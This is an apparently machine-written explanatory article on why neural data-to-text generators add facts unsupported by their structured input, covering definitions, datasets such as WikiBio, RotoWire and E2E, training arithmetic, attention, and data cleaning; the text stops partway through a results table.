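# Unsupported facts in text generated from structured data: why neural generators add them, and how content selection and alignment suppress them

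## Generating text from data, and what counts as unsupported

Data-to-text generation is the branch of natural language generation that produces written text from structured data. Examples include writing a weather forecast from meteorological measurements, a match report from a table of scores, or a short biography from a list of facts. The first commercial systems, in the early 1990s, produced weather forecasts. Since about 2016, most research systems have been neural networks trained on large collections of data paired with human-written text. Their output is usually fluent but often contains statements that the data do not support, which is a serious fault when the data are a patient's record or a table of experimental results.

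The structured input is the source. The human-written text that accompanies it in a dataset, for training or for scoring, is the reference text. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2018), in *Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data*, illustrate the trouble between the two with the film-maker Robert Flaherty. His Wikipedia article has an infobox, the panel of facts beside the text, with these entries:

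| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Occupation | Film-maker |
| Spouse | Frances Johnson Hubbard |
| Born | 16 February 1884, Iron Mountain, Michigan |
| Died | 23 July 1951, Dummerston, Vermont |
| Cause of death | Cerebral thrombosis |

The opening paragraphs of the article (the abstract) cover much more, including *Nanook of the North*, the later films, Flaherty's standing as father of the documentary, and an Academy Award nomination for his wife. One sentence says he was "married to writer Frances H. Flaherty from 1914" until his death. The words "married to Frances H. Flaherty" express the spouse entry, but "from 1914" and "writer", which sits in the middle of the supported phrase, match nothing in the infobox. Unsupported stretches like these are called unaligned spans, and a reference text with at least one of them is a divergent reference. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata want a generator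 to produce a much shorter text that gives Flaherty's dates, profession and marriage but leaves out 1914 and the films.

### Kinds of error

Unsupported content is anything in a text that a reader could not infer from the source, whether or not it is true. It takes three forms, and omission is the opposite fault. The examples below are made up, except for "from 1914".

| Kind | Example, given the Flaherty infobox | Usual term |
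|---|---|---|
| Unsupported and true | He married in 1914 | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Unsupported and false | He married in 1920 | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Contradicts the source | He died in 1961 | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Omission | His profession is missing | None |

The terms in the last column come from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), and a more recent survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), still uses them. Ji and colleagues take their data-to-text examples from basketball. If the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, a report that gives their record as "18-4" contradicts it. A report that Houston "has won two straight games" may be right or wrong, and the table doesn't show which. Contradictions can be quite serious in practice. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a basic neural generator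 that, given data on Aaron Moores, a British swimmer born in Trowbridge, wrote about a "Donald Moores" from the United States.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are widely used but not consistently defined. Ji and colleagues cite *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) for the distinction. In that paper, an intrinsic hallucination misuses information in the source, while an extrinsic one ignores the source altogether. Maynez and colleagues class a news summary's description of the politician Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor" as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty, though they note only that the article does not confirm the claim. Under Ji and colleagues' wording, a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts is extrinsic. Two studies can therefore report different intrinsic and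 extrinsic rates for the same outputs, a problem that the terms "unsupported" and "contradicting" avoid.

Researchers differ on whether a true but unsupported addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues think that in summarization it often should not, because background knowledge makes for a richer summary. In their study, a pretrained generator correctly supplied the year 2016 for an election that the article left undated. But when they had people check summaries of 500 BBC articles, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That figure comes from news summaries by models from 2020 or earlier, and models with more knowledge should do better. Data-to-text researchers have mostly counted even true additions as errors. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues told their raters to mark down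 any information missing from the table "even if it is true". The argument for this rule is that a generator given only the infobox cannot determine whether a missing year is 1914 or 1920, so a correct year comes from luck or from memory that nobody can check against the source. Faithfulness, the degree to which a text contains only what its source supports, is therefore different from factual accuracy.

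Omission drops out of the intrinsic and extrinsic scheme entirely, as van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, points out. His own analysis builds on a definition by Dušek and Kasner and rests on the logical relation "follows from", applied in both directions. If the text does not follow from the source, the text contains a hallucination. If the source does not follow from the text, there is an omission. Suppose the source describes a cheap Italian restaurant:

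- "An Italian restaurant" is too weak, because the price is gone.
- "An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" is too strong, because nothing in the source concerns vegetarian food.
- "A vegetarian restaurant" is logically independent of the source. It adds one thing and drops two.
- "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the source.

Ji and colleagues would classify both vegetarian examples as extrinsic hallucination, although only one of them also loses information. An omission can also remove only part of an attribute's information. If the source gives the temperature as above 22 degrees, "above 21" is true but less specific than the source.

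Van Deemter notes that the test in both directions suits only tasks where the text must express everything in the source. A two-sentence biography can reasonably leave out Flaherty's cerebral thrombosis but not the fact that he made films, and logic alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. An omission is therefore a fact that the text should express but does not, and which facts it should express depends on the task. Coverage, the number of source facts that a text expresses, is easier to count but is a weaker measure of quality.

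*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed, from translations unrelated to their source text, through summaries with unsupported spans, to its common present sense of fluent but factually wrong output. The paper proposes that evaluators state which "reference world" they use to determine what is true, and it counts an output as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false in that world. With the Flaherty infobox as the reference world, "from 1914" would be unknown rather than false, so the definition would not count it as a hallucination unless the evaluator also treated the infobox as complete. This makes the definition awkward for data-to-text work, where such additions are the main concern.

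The hardest cases involve inference. Someone born in Paris is probably French, but a generator that writes "French" has added a nationality that the source does not list. The Flaherty example contains several such inferences. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's short target text calls him American, based on his birthplace in Michigan. It names his wife Frances H. Flaherty, while the infobox lists her as Hubbard. It also keeps "until his death in 1951", although the infobox lists a wife and a date of death but not how long the marriage lasted.

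Most definitions allow some inference. Maynez and colleagues exempt anything that a reader can infer from the document. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, accept a phrase if the table states it or logically implies it, and Dhingra and colleagues accept whatever one can reasonably infer. The "reasonably" standard is hard to apply consistently. When three workers judged whether a reference text contained only information inferable from its table, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Dhingra and colleagues found that the workers sometimes disagreed about what the table implied. Van Deemter also leaves open whether a highly probable inference counts as a hallucination. Any published rate of unsupported content therefore depends somewhat on how lenient the annotators were about cases like "American".

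### From separate steps to one network

Older systems had fewer ways to add unsupported facts. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, describe the traditional design as three modules: content planning picks the parts of the input to express, sentence planning distributes them over sentences, and surface realization produces the wording. Content selection, which decides what information to convey, was thus a separate step, and domain experts usually wrote its rules. For Flaherty, a rule might select the spouse entry and a template might read "[NAME] was married to [SPOUSE]". The result is stiff, but the template has no slot for a wedding year, so no year can appear. Any false statement must come from an error in the data, a rule or a template, where an engineer can find it.

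Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) write in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* that neural systems blur the line between what to say and how to say it. One network learns both tasks from pairs of source and reference text, and no component holds an explicit list of chosen facts. The network learns selection only from which words tend to appear in the references. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata split the missing selection step in two. Data selection identifies the source facts that the reference text expresses (the spouse but not the cause of death). Text selection identifies the words in the reference text that the source supports ("married to" but not "from 1914"). With clean data, only data selection is needed, because every word has some support in the source. When the text was written independently of the source, text selection is needed too.

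### The encoder-decoder

The standard neural generator of 2016 to 2021 was the encoder-decoder with attention. Call the source $X$ and the text $Y$, with words $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ The network assigns a probability to the whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{|Y|} P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, X)$$

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it and the source. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's version is typical in how it computes the factors. The encoder, a recurrent network that processes a sequence item by item, turns each property and its value into a vector $\mathbf{p}_i$, a list of numbers. The Flaherty table above would become five vectors. The decoder, another recurrent network, maintains a vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ that summarizes the words produced so far. Attention then compares $\mathbf{h}_t$ with every source vector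 and converts the comparisons into weights:

$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{h}_t \cdot \mathbf{p}_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\mathbf{h}_t \cdot \mathbf{p}_j)}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti}\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

The dot product $\mathbf{h}_t \cdot \mathbf{p}_i$ is large when a source entry is relevant to the current position. After "Flaherty was married to", a well-trained network might put a weight of 0.9 on the spouse entry and spread the other 0.1 over the rest. The weighted sum $\mathbf{c}_t$ is then mostly the spouse vector. A final layer combines $\mathbf{c}_t$ with $\mathbf{h}_t$ and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and "Frances" should get a high one. The decoder appends a word, updates $\mathbf{h}_t$ and repeats until it produces an end marker. The weights sum to 1 even where no entry is relevant, which becomes a problem on unaligned spans.

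Both $\mathbf{h}_t$ and $\mathbf{c}_t$ influence each word, but the formula does not fix how much each contributes. A word can be probable because the source supports it or because it often follows the previous words.

Names are a difficulty of their own. A network's vocabulary is finite, and Lebret and colleagues' biographies contain over 400,000 different words, many of them rare surnames. Their solution was to let the model copy. Besides the ordinary vocabulary, it scores positions in the table, so that it can produce an unknown surname as "second word of the name field". Wiseman and colleagues describe a common alternative, in which a hidden yes-or-no variable $z_t$ records whether word $t$ is a copy. Leaving out the conditioning on earlier words and the source, their "conditional copy" model computes

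$$p(y_t) = p(z_t = 1)\,p_{\text{copy}}(y_t) + p(z_t = 0)\,p_{\text{gen}}(y_t)$$

Here $p_{\text{copy}}$ distributes probability over values in the source only, and $p_{\text{gen}}$ over the vocabulary. In the "joint copy" variant, a single distribution covers both source values and ordinary words. Copying makes it more likely that a name or number in the output occurs in the source, but the model can still put it in the wrong place. For example, it could copy 1951, Flaherty's year of death, after "married from".

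Training is by maximum likelihood. The network receives a source and its reference text, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} \log P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, X)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the reference text. A word predicted with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one predicted with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training reduces the loss most by raising the probability of words that the network currently rates as unlikely. Every word in the reference adds to the loss in the same way, whether or not the infobox supports it, so "from" and "1914" are treated the same as "married".

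Large language models have a different architecture, but they also predict each word from the words before it. They receive the source data as a string of text, with markup to show its structure.

### The main datasets

Most of the evidence on unsupported content comes from five English datasets.

- WikiBio, from Lebret and colleagues, pairs the infoboxes of 728,321 Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of each article.
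- RotoWire, from Wiseman and colleagues, pairs the statistics of about 4,900 professional basketball games, some 628 records per game, with journalists' summaries averaging 337 words.
- E2E, which Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, introduced, has 50,602 short restaurant descriptions by crowd workers, who saw three to eight attributes such as food, area and price range, mostly as pictures.
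- WebNLG pairs one to five database facts, each a triple such as "John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio", with sentences that people wrote for them; the release in *Sticking to the Facts* (2019) has 42,873 pairs.
- ToTTo, from Parikh and colleagues, has over 120,000 training examples, each consisting of a Wikipedia table with a few highlighted cells and a Wikipedia sentence from which annotators deleted whatever the table did not support.

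The datasets differ in how much content selection they leave to the generator. In WebNLG, the text should cover every triple, and in ToTTo, highlighted cells indicate the topic. E2E's crowd workers could skip an attribute they thought unimportant. WikiBio and RotoWire don't indicate which facts belong in the text, and their reference texts come from writers who were not working from the tables.

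## How data and text written separately come to disagree

Researchers use reference texts written by outsiders because neural generators need far more text than anyone can afford to commission. Older datasets were small and simple. Wiseman and colleagues describe two, RoboCup with 1,900 examples and WeatherGov with 22,100, each with a vocabulary of about 400 words. Web pages that already pair a table with prose about the same subject are a cheaper source.

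### Pairing after the fact

Lebret and colleagues built WikiBio automatically from the September 2015 English Wikipedia, pairing a sentence with an infobox from the same page whether or not they contained the same facts. *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata* (Chisholm, Radford and Hachey, 2017) uses over 400,000 similar pairs, made from Wikipedia first sentences and Wikidata, a separate database. In the paper's example about the squash player Mathias Tuomi, the sentence includes some of the database values and leaves out others.

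Wikipedia's editors don't need to make an article's infobox and text match, because readers see both side by side and can find in one what is missing from the other. An editor who adds a birth date to the opening sentence, for example, doesn't have to add it to the infobox. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata describe such data and text as often "independently edited".

RotoWire's journalists wrote for fantasy basketball players, who run imaginary teams that score points from real players' statistics. This audience cares about numbers, which suited Wiseman and colleagues because they wanted texts that mainly convey what is in the database. They also collected 10,900 longer reports by fans from the site SBNation, but concentrated on RotoWire because the fans often wrote about things other than the statistics. But fantasy players also want to know who is injured and whom a team plays next, and a box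 score includes neither. A box score also doesn't determine which report someone will write about it. Iso, Uehara and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* that some games in RotoWire have two reports, sometimes with one in the training data and the other in the test or validation data.

### Facts skipped and facts added

The pairs disagree in two directions. The text skips facts in the source, and it contains spans that the source does not support.

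Writers skip much of the data. Wang (2019), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, counted about 494 records per game in an enlarged RotoWire, of which the average report expresses about 27. For WikiBio, Dhingra and colleagues calculated what share of each infobox entry's words recur in the same order in the reference text. The share averaged about 0.4, whereas it was often 1 in WebNLG, whose writers worked from the facts.

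When a text should cover only part of the source, the facts it skips are useful. The generator has every record in its input, whether or not the text uses it, so it can learn which records reporters care about. But the input gives the generator no basis for working out the words of an unaligned span. A reference can also be free of unsupported content and still cover the source poorly. Dhingra and colleagues found that such references in WikiBio tended to leave out a lot of the table.

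Both kinds of mismatch occur in the short WikiBio pair that *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti et al., 2021) uses as its example. The infobox of the cyclist Kian Emadi has eight entries: name, full name (Kian Emadi-Coffin), current team (retired), discipline (track), role (rider), rider type (sprinter), professional years (2012–present) and professional team (Sky Track Cycling). The reference text is "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist".

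| Words in the text | Matching entry | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| kian emadi | Name | Yes |
| born 29 july 1992 | None | No |
| is a | None needed | No fact to support |
| british | None | No |
| track | Discipline | Yes |
| cyclist | Role, with help from the team's name | Yes, by inference |

Four of the sentence's eight content words (29, July, 1992 and British) have no support in the data. The sentence also omits five entries: the full name, the retirement, the rider type, the years and the team. The retirement and the years conflict, since a retired rider's career cannot run to the present. Presumably someone updated one field but not the other.

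The first sentence of a Wikipedia biography normally gives the person's birth date and nationality, so other biographies state these facts even when their infoboxes omit them. Rebuffel and colleagues also show the infobox of the golfer Ryan Moore. It lists his wife, his college and his best results in the four major tournaments, but not his birth date or nationality, which both appear in the first sentence of his article.

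### How much of WikiBio diverges

Dhingra and colleagues had three workers check each WikiBio pair in their audit for unsupported content, and took the majority vote. The tables fully supported 38% of the references, and the other 62% diverged from their tables.

Agreement between the workers was low, with a kappa of 0.30. Three people answering a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so a pair that split the workers got as firm a label as one on which they all agreed. Stricter or more lenient workers could have changed the 62% considerably. They seem unlikely to have made divergence rare, though, because another result from the same study also suggests that it was common. The workers who compared pairs of texts for the same table, marking down even true additions, rated the Wikipedia sentences below the output of the best neural generator, a network with a copying mechanism.

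A reference counts toward the 62% whether it adds one unsupported word or ten. To estimate the share of unsupported words, Rebuffel and colleagues used a program to label every word in the WikiBio references, and it marked 23.8% of them as unsupported. Compared with human labels on 300 sentences, about a fifth of the program's marks were wrong, and it missed about 40% of the words that people had marked. The 23.8% is therefore a rough estimate, more likely too low than too high.

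### What RotoWire's reporters added

Wang found that about 40% of the content of RotoWire reports does not map directly to any record in the box score. He sorted the ungrounded sentences in 30 randomly chosen reports into five types.

| Type of content | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier games and career records | 43.9% | A player's recent scoring average |
| Team schedule | 21.0% | The next opponent |
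| Events during the game | 14.7% | A winning shot with one second left |
| Judgments drawn from the numbers | 14.7% | A player "carried" the team |
| Totals over several players | 5.7% | Two stars' combined points |

The 40% slightly overstates the amount of unsupported content. The totals can be inferred by adding up two players' points from the box score, and some of the judgments may be inferable too. But the other three types make up about 80% of the sentences, and they can't be inferred from a single game's statistics. For example, one report explains that Dwight Howard had missed 11 games with a knee injury, but the box score only covers what he did that night.

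Wang then removed most of this material using rules that match each number in a report to a record. For example, the rules match the number in "Channing Frye furnished 12 points" to the entry for Frye's points. They assign a pronoun to the player or team mentioned last. Wang kept a run of sentences about one player or team if at least one of its numbers matched a record. He estimates that the rules find 95% of the true matches and that 98% of the matches they make are correct. He also added team statistics that reporters use but the tables lacked, such as the points scored by the bench, and collected about 2,600 newer games.

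The purified reports average 206 words, down from 334, but they express slightly more records than before (28.5 against 27.2) because of the added statistics. Well over a third of the original text had therefore contributed almost nothing that the rules could match to the data. The purification is still fairly coarse because the rules keep or drop whole sentences, so a remark about an injury survives if it shares a sentence with a correct point total.

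To test the effect on generators, Wang retrained three existing models on the purified text, kept all other settings the same, and tested them on the original reports. The first model is an encoder-decoder with conditional copying, the second selects records before generating text, and the third keeps a memory of each player and team. The table shows the share of facts extracted from their output that matched the box score, and their BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with the reference text.

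| Model | Matching facts, original training | Matching facts, purified training | BLEU, original training | BLEU, purified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional copy | 74.8% | 79.9% | 14.2 | 8.7 |
| Record selection | 87.5% | 91.5% | 16.5 | 10.3 |
| Entity memory | 91.9% | 93.1% | 16.1 | 10.2 |

All three models became more accurate, by one to five percentage points. BLEU fell sharply, mainly because the retrained models wrote shorter texts while the test references still contained the streaks and schedules. The entity-memory model's output also became less varied, with nearly all of its texts now opening with the score and a stock phrase about which team shot better.

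The accuracy figures probably understate the benefit. They cover only facts that the rules can extract, which pair a player or team with a number that belongs in a box score column. The rules extract no such fact from an invented winning streak, so a model that stops inventing streaks doesn't score higher. The table shows a side effect, which Wang attributes to less interference from unsupported numbers in the training text, so that the models learn better when to copy a number and from where.

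Wang's reading of model output for 30 games gives more direct evidence. After the record-selecting model was trained on the full purified dataset, about 3% of its sentences were ungrounded, compared with more than a third in the original human reports. There is no matching count for the same model trained on those original reports. About 12% of the purified-data model's sentences still made a wrong claim, for example by giving one player's statistics to another. Cleaner training text seems to reduce unsupported additions much more than contradictions.

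### Noise when the writers see the data

Paid workers wrote the E2E dataset's texts from the data, which avoided having to pair the two afterwards, but the texts still disagree with the data quite often. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) describes how the texts were collected. Workers saw a restaurant's attributes as a written list in 80% of cases and as pictures in the other 20%. They were told to express every attribute but were not penalised for skipping one. They earned $0.02 per text, which should have taken about 20 seconds to write. Automatic checks rejected work that was too fast, too short, repeated or full of odd characters, but none compared the meaning of the text with the attributes.

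The E2E dataset's makers checked a random sample of 50 pairs of data and text. They found that 30 matched exactly, 11 texts left something out and 9 added something. The common claim that 40% of E2E is noisy comes from this sample, which is small enough that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The same check on two older restaurant datasets found 3 faulty texts in 50 in one and none in the other.

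Many of the E2E faults are minor. Often the only problem is that workers left out the word "restaurant" when it was in the data or used it when it wasn't, and a picture can hardly show that detail. Other faults would mislead a customer. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) gives examples in which one worker moved a riverside coffee shop to the city centre and another changed "less than £20" to "a price range of £20".

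Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser also ran a matching script over the whole dataset. They report a slot error rate, which is the number of added, missing and wrong values divided by the number of attributes in the source, and for the training texts it came to 17.69%. This is a rate per attribute, so it does not conflict with the 40% of texts that contain at least one error. The script is imperfect too, with mistakes in 39 of the 200 pairs that they checked by hand. Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022), in *E2E Refined Dataset*, later corrected the labels manually and counted the errors:

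| Error | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | 10,931 | 1,096 | 1,315 |
| Added value | 10,028 | 263 | 16 |
| Wrong value | 9,290 | 794 | 945 |

For the 42,061 training texts, which have about 5.5 attributes each, this is a slot error rate of roughly 13%. The test set has only 16 additions, compared with 10,028 in training. This is probably because the count includes an addition only where the data leave one of the eight attributes blank, and the test sources are fuller, with 6.9 attributes on average. A generator tested on E2E also has few blanks to fill, which may partly explain why studies on this dataset report more omissions than additions.

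Such data is hard to repair. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser kept the E2E texts and changed the attributes to fit them, and retraining on the result greatly reduced errors. Yet Toyama and colleagues still found 4,475 added and 5,795 wrong values in the training part of the cleaned version. Researchers still use E2E, including Vázquez and Torres (2026) in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*. They also mention a synthetic dialogue dataset, built with a large language model, that has fewer hallucinations and omissions than the human-written ones.

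### Editing the text to fit the table

Parikh and colleagues wanted ToTTo to have the variety of natural sentences without the unsupported content, so they started from existing Wikipedia sentences and paid people to edit them. Three rules found candidate pairs. A sentence qualified if it shared a number of at least three non-zero digits (dates excluded) with a table on the same page, if it matched three or more cells in one row, or if it linked to a list page whose table linked back. Annotators then worked through each pair in steps:

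1. They highlighted the table cells that supported the sentence. If no cell did, the work on that pair ended, which happened in about 30% of cases.
2. They deleted every phrase that the highlighted cells did not support. At this step they could only delete.
3. They replaced a pronoun or other unclear reference with a name, at most once per sentence, and repaired the grammar.
4. A second group of annotators, who could see the highlighted cells, corrected the grammar again.

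One original sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker stated that she was selected for the 1995 World Championships "after winning the German under-23 100 m title". The table lists the championships but not the national title. The final version states only that Becker competed at the championships, individually and in the relay.

Deletion changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 words to 15.9. Even among pairs chosen for their overlap, about 40% of the words had to be deleted, which is close to Wang's figure for basketball. The annotators also agreed well, with all three highlighting exactly the same cells in 74% of cases and a kappa of 0.86. Identifying the cells behind a sentence does seem easier than giving a single verdict on the whole sentence, although the task differs from the one Dhingra and colleagues set for WikiBio.

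The resulting dataset is much cleaner. Raters who judged the ToTTo references as if they were a model's output found 93.6% of them faithful. The better of two pretrained networks reached only 76.2% despite training on this clean text, so noisy references cannot be the only cause of unsupported content. Rebuffel and colleagues trained on the unedited sentences to test their method on very noisy data.

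A generator trained on ToTTo does not learn content selection, because its input already marks the cells to describe. In the median table, annotators highlighted 3 of 87 cells. Anyone who wants to use the generator on a new table must first choose the cells or build another system to choose them. Parikh and colleagues designed the task this way because they consider open-ended selection too subjective to evaluate well.

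Highlighting also leaves a practical problem, because some correct sentences depend on the rest of the table. One reference, for example, describes the American football player Travis Kelce's figures for one season as career highs, which nobody can verify without seeing his other seasons. Yet Parikh and colleagues' network did far better with only the highlighted cells and their headers (BLEU 43.9) than with the full table and the highlights marked in it (26.8).

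## Why a generator learns to add facts

Maximum-likelihood training makes a network imitate what its reference texts usually contain, and in a corpus such as WikiBio, those texts usually contain facts that the tables lack. The loss is computed the same way for supported and unsupported words, so whether the network makes a particular addition depends mostly on how many references contain it.

### The missing nationality

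An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 1,000 tables give a name, a birth date and an occupation but no nationality, and that nothing else in them hints at one. Of the 1,000 reference texts, 400 call the person "american", 300 name some other nationality and 300 name none. If the network assigns these outcomes the probabilities $p_{\text{am}}$, $p_{\text{other}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$, this one choice contributes

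$$\mathcal{L} = -400\log p_{\text{am}} - 300\log p_{\text{other}} - 300\log p_{\text{none}}$$

to the total loss. The minimum, about 1,089, is where the probabilities equal the observed shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A faithful network that put 0.98 on leaving the nationality out and 0.01 on each alternative would have a loss of about 3,230, so further training would make it less faithful. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not help either, because 0.4 is already the best possible fit for "american".

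Most generators then output the most likely word at each step, or use beam search, which extends several of the most likely partial texts in parallel. The word "american" has a probability of 0.4, leaving the nationality out has 0.3, and the other nationalities share the remaining 0.3. Picking the most likely word therefore puts "american" into all 1,000 texts, although only 700 references name any nationality. Going by the references, 400 texts are right, 300 are wrong, and 300 are impossible to check.

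Drawing words at random according to their probabilities would give only about 700 additions, but they would be less accurate. Of the 400 Americans, the generator would call about 160 American and give 120 another nationality. Among people whose nationality appears in the references, only about a third of the nationalities it named would be right, compared with 57% if it always wrote "american".

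Rebuffel and colleagues print an output that follows this pattern. The infobox for the scholar Wayne Dynes has a birth date and three occupations (professor, historian and encyclopedist) but no nationality. A standard encoder-decoder called him "an american historian and encyclopedist".

Real tables often contain hints, and a network learns to use them. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's data for the footballer Kirill Moryganov list several Russian clubs but no nationality, and their basic generator correctly called him Russian. The same process can go wrong when the hint is weak. *Sticking to the Facts* gives the example of Frank Lino, whose infobox contains little more than a birth date, a birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". His reference text describes a member of the Bonanno crime family, but a standard network with a copying mechanism called him a "criminal defense attorney",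 which the paper describes as loosely related to "FBI". In both cases the network wrote what tends to accompany such entries in the training data. It has no separate procedure for sound inferences, so training does not distinguish inference from invention, which annotators also find hard to tell apart.

### Common additions survive and rare ones disappear

The same arithmetic explains why a generator omits additions that vary a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of the 1,000 references end after the occupation, while 700 go on to mention a prize, an employer or a famous relative, with no continuation shared by more than ten texts. Ending the sentence then has a probability of 0.3, and each continuation has at most 0.01. A generator that picks the most likely option therefore always ends the sentence after the occupation.

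A generator can add fewer unsupported facts than its references contain. Dynes's reference text calls him an "art historian" and a "bibliographer", neither of which is in his infobox. The standard network dropped both but kept "american". Across WikiBio, Rebuffel and colleagues' automatic labels mark about 4% of the words in that network's output as unsupported, compared with about 24% in the references.

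In practice, the network generates one word at a time, and additions with different content often begin the same way. If all 700 continuations started with "who", that word would have a probability of 0.7, making it much more likely than ending the sentence. The generator would then have to complete the clause. It can therefore reproduce a common form of addition even when the content differs in every reference.

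Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata replaced each year that was in the text but not in the data with the placeholder YEAR, which happens to make this visible. Their basic generator wrote that the singer Dorsey Burnette was a member of a band "from YEAR to YEAR". The data include the band but not the dates, so the network had learned that dates belong there but had none to insert. Without the placeholder, it would presumably have written two plausible years. The generators also invented a patronymic, the middle name that Russians derive from their father's name, for Moryganov. His real one is Andreyevich, which is not in the data. The basic generator wrote Mikhailovich, and a version trained with a different method wrote Viktorovich.

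### When the previous words predict better than the source

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata explain the phrase "from 1914" by noting that such phrases are very common in passages about marriages and club memberships. The probability from the preceding words therefore outweighs the evidence from the input, and the network produces the phrase even when no fact supports it.

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, used this to find unsupported words in reference texts. She compared two networks with the same architecture, one given the table and the text so far, and the other given only the text so far. If the table lists a birth month, the first network should put nearly all its probability on that month, while the second spreads it over all twelve. If the reference calls someone "a french writer" but the table gives only the profession, the first network predicts "writer" after "a"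 and gives "french" a low probability. The second keeps some probability for any common continuation, including nationalities, so it gives "french" a higher probability than the first does. Filippova's score for a reference is the share of its words for which the network with the table predicts a different word and the network without the table gives the actual word a higher probability.

The comparison works less well for the additions that a generator is most likely to copy. In the invented example, "american" is also the most likely word for the network with the table. That network therefore predicts the word correctly in all 400 references that contain it, and none of these additions counts towards the score. Filippova notes that the more faithful the network with the table is, the sharper the contrast between the two networks. Her method also doesn't count learned inferences towards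 the score. The reference text "ozren nedoklan was a yugoslav footballer and manager" scores zero although the table has no occupation field and doesn't contain "yugoslav". She explains that the two occupations follow from the clubs and the years as manager.

### Where attention goes when no fact fits

Attention may make the problem worse, because its weights must sum to one even at words that no entry supports. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata argue that, on an unaligned span, the mechanism still distributes its weights over the entries as if they supported the words. Suppose that at "1914" in the Flaherty text the weights were 0.6 on the spouse, 0.3 on the date of death and 0.1 on the rest (invented numbers). The training step would then raise the probability of a year given a context vector made up mainly of those two entries. After enough similar examples, the generator learns to write a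 wedding year when the input contains a spouse entry.

*Sticking to the Facts* loosens this constraint by adding 1 to the denominator of the attention formula. Writing $e_s$ for the score of entry $s$, the weight becomes

$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(e_s)}{1 + \sum_{s'} \exp(e_{s'})}$$

When two entries both score −3, ordinary attention gives each a weight of 0.5. The changed formula gives each about 0.045, so the source has little influence on the next word. The paper then measures how much of each prediction comes from the source, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words with support in the table typically scored 0.6 to 0.9. Hallucinated words scored 0.2 to 0.5, but so did ordinary connecting words such as "born" and "is", which need no support. This is consistent with the paper's conjecture that unsupported content comes mainly from the preceding words.

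The constraint on the weights is probably a secondary cause, though. The 0.4 for "american" follows from the loss alone, so it would be the same with any form of attention. The network's final layer can also learn to give the context vector little influence. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata added an empty entry to every source, so attention weight could fall on an entry with no facts in it, but their basic generator still added an unsupported patronymic to Moryganov's name.

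Attention can also track the input facts quite closely. In *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, Juraska and Walker (2021) used the attention weights of two pretrained networks, T5 and BART, to infer which attributes a text mentions. Using these inferences to choose among candidate texts greatly reduced errors on three datasets. But weights that reveal which attributes a text mentions do not necessarily reveal whether it adds other facts.

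### A test on restaurant descriptions

If noisy pairs cause errors, cleaning the pairs should reduce the errors. Dušek and colleagues tested this with their cleaned version of E2E, in which they had changed the attributes to fit the texts. They measured the result by slot error rate (SER), the number of added, missing and wrong values divided by the number of attributes in the source. For example, the worker who moved a riverside coffee shop to the city centre also left out its price range, which makes two errors for seven source attributes, a rate of 2/7, or 29%. The matching script recognises only E2E's eight attributes, so it would not count an invented claim about the age of the building.

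The main generator was TGen, a standard encoder-decoder with attention. It can run with a reranker, which estimates the attributes each candidate text from beam search expresses and picks the candidate with the lowest estimated error rate. Dušek and colleagues trained TGen on the original data, on the fully cleaned data and on two partly cleaned versions. Cleaning changed the source and left the text fixed, deleting attributes the text didn't mention and inserting ones that only the text mentioned. The results below are averages over five training runs, tested on the original test set. The columns for added, missing and wrong values are for TGen without the reranker.

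| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | SER, no reranker | SER, with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% | 4.27% |
| Only additions cleaned | 0.01% | 13.08% | 0.00% | 13.09% | 3.09% |
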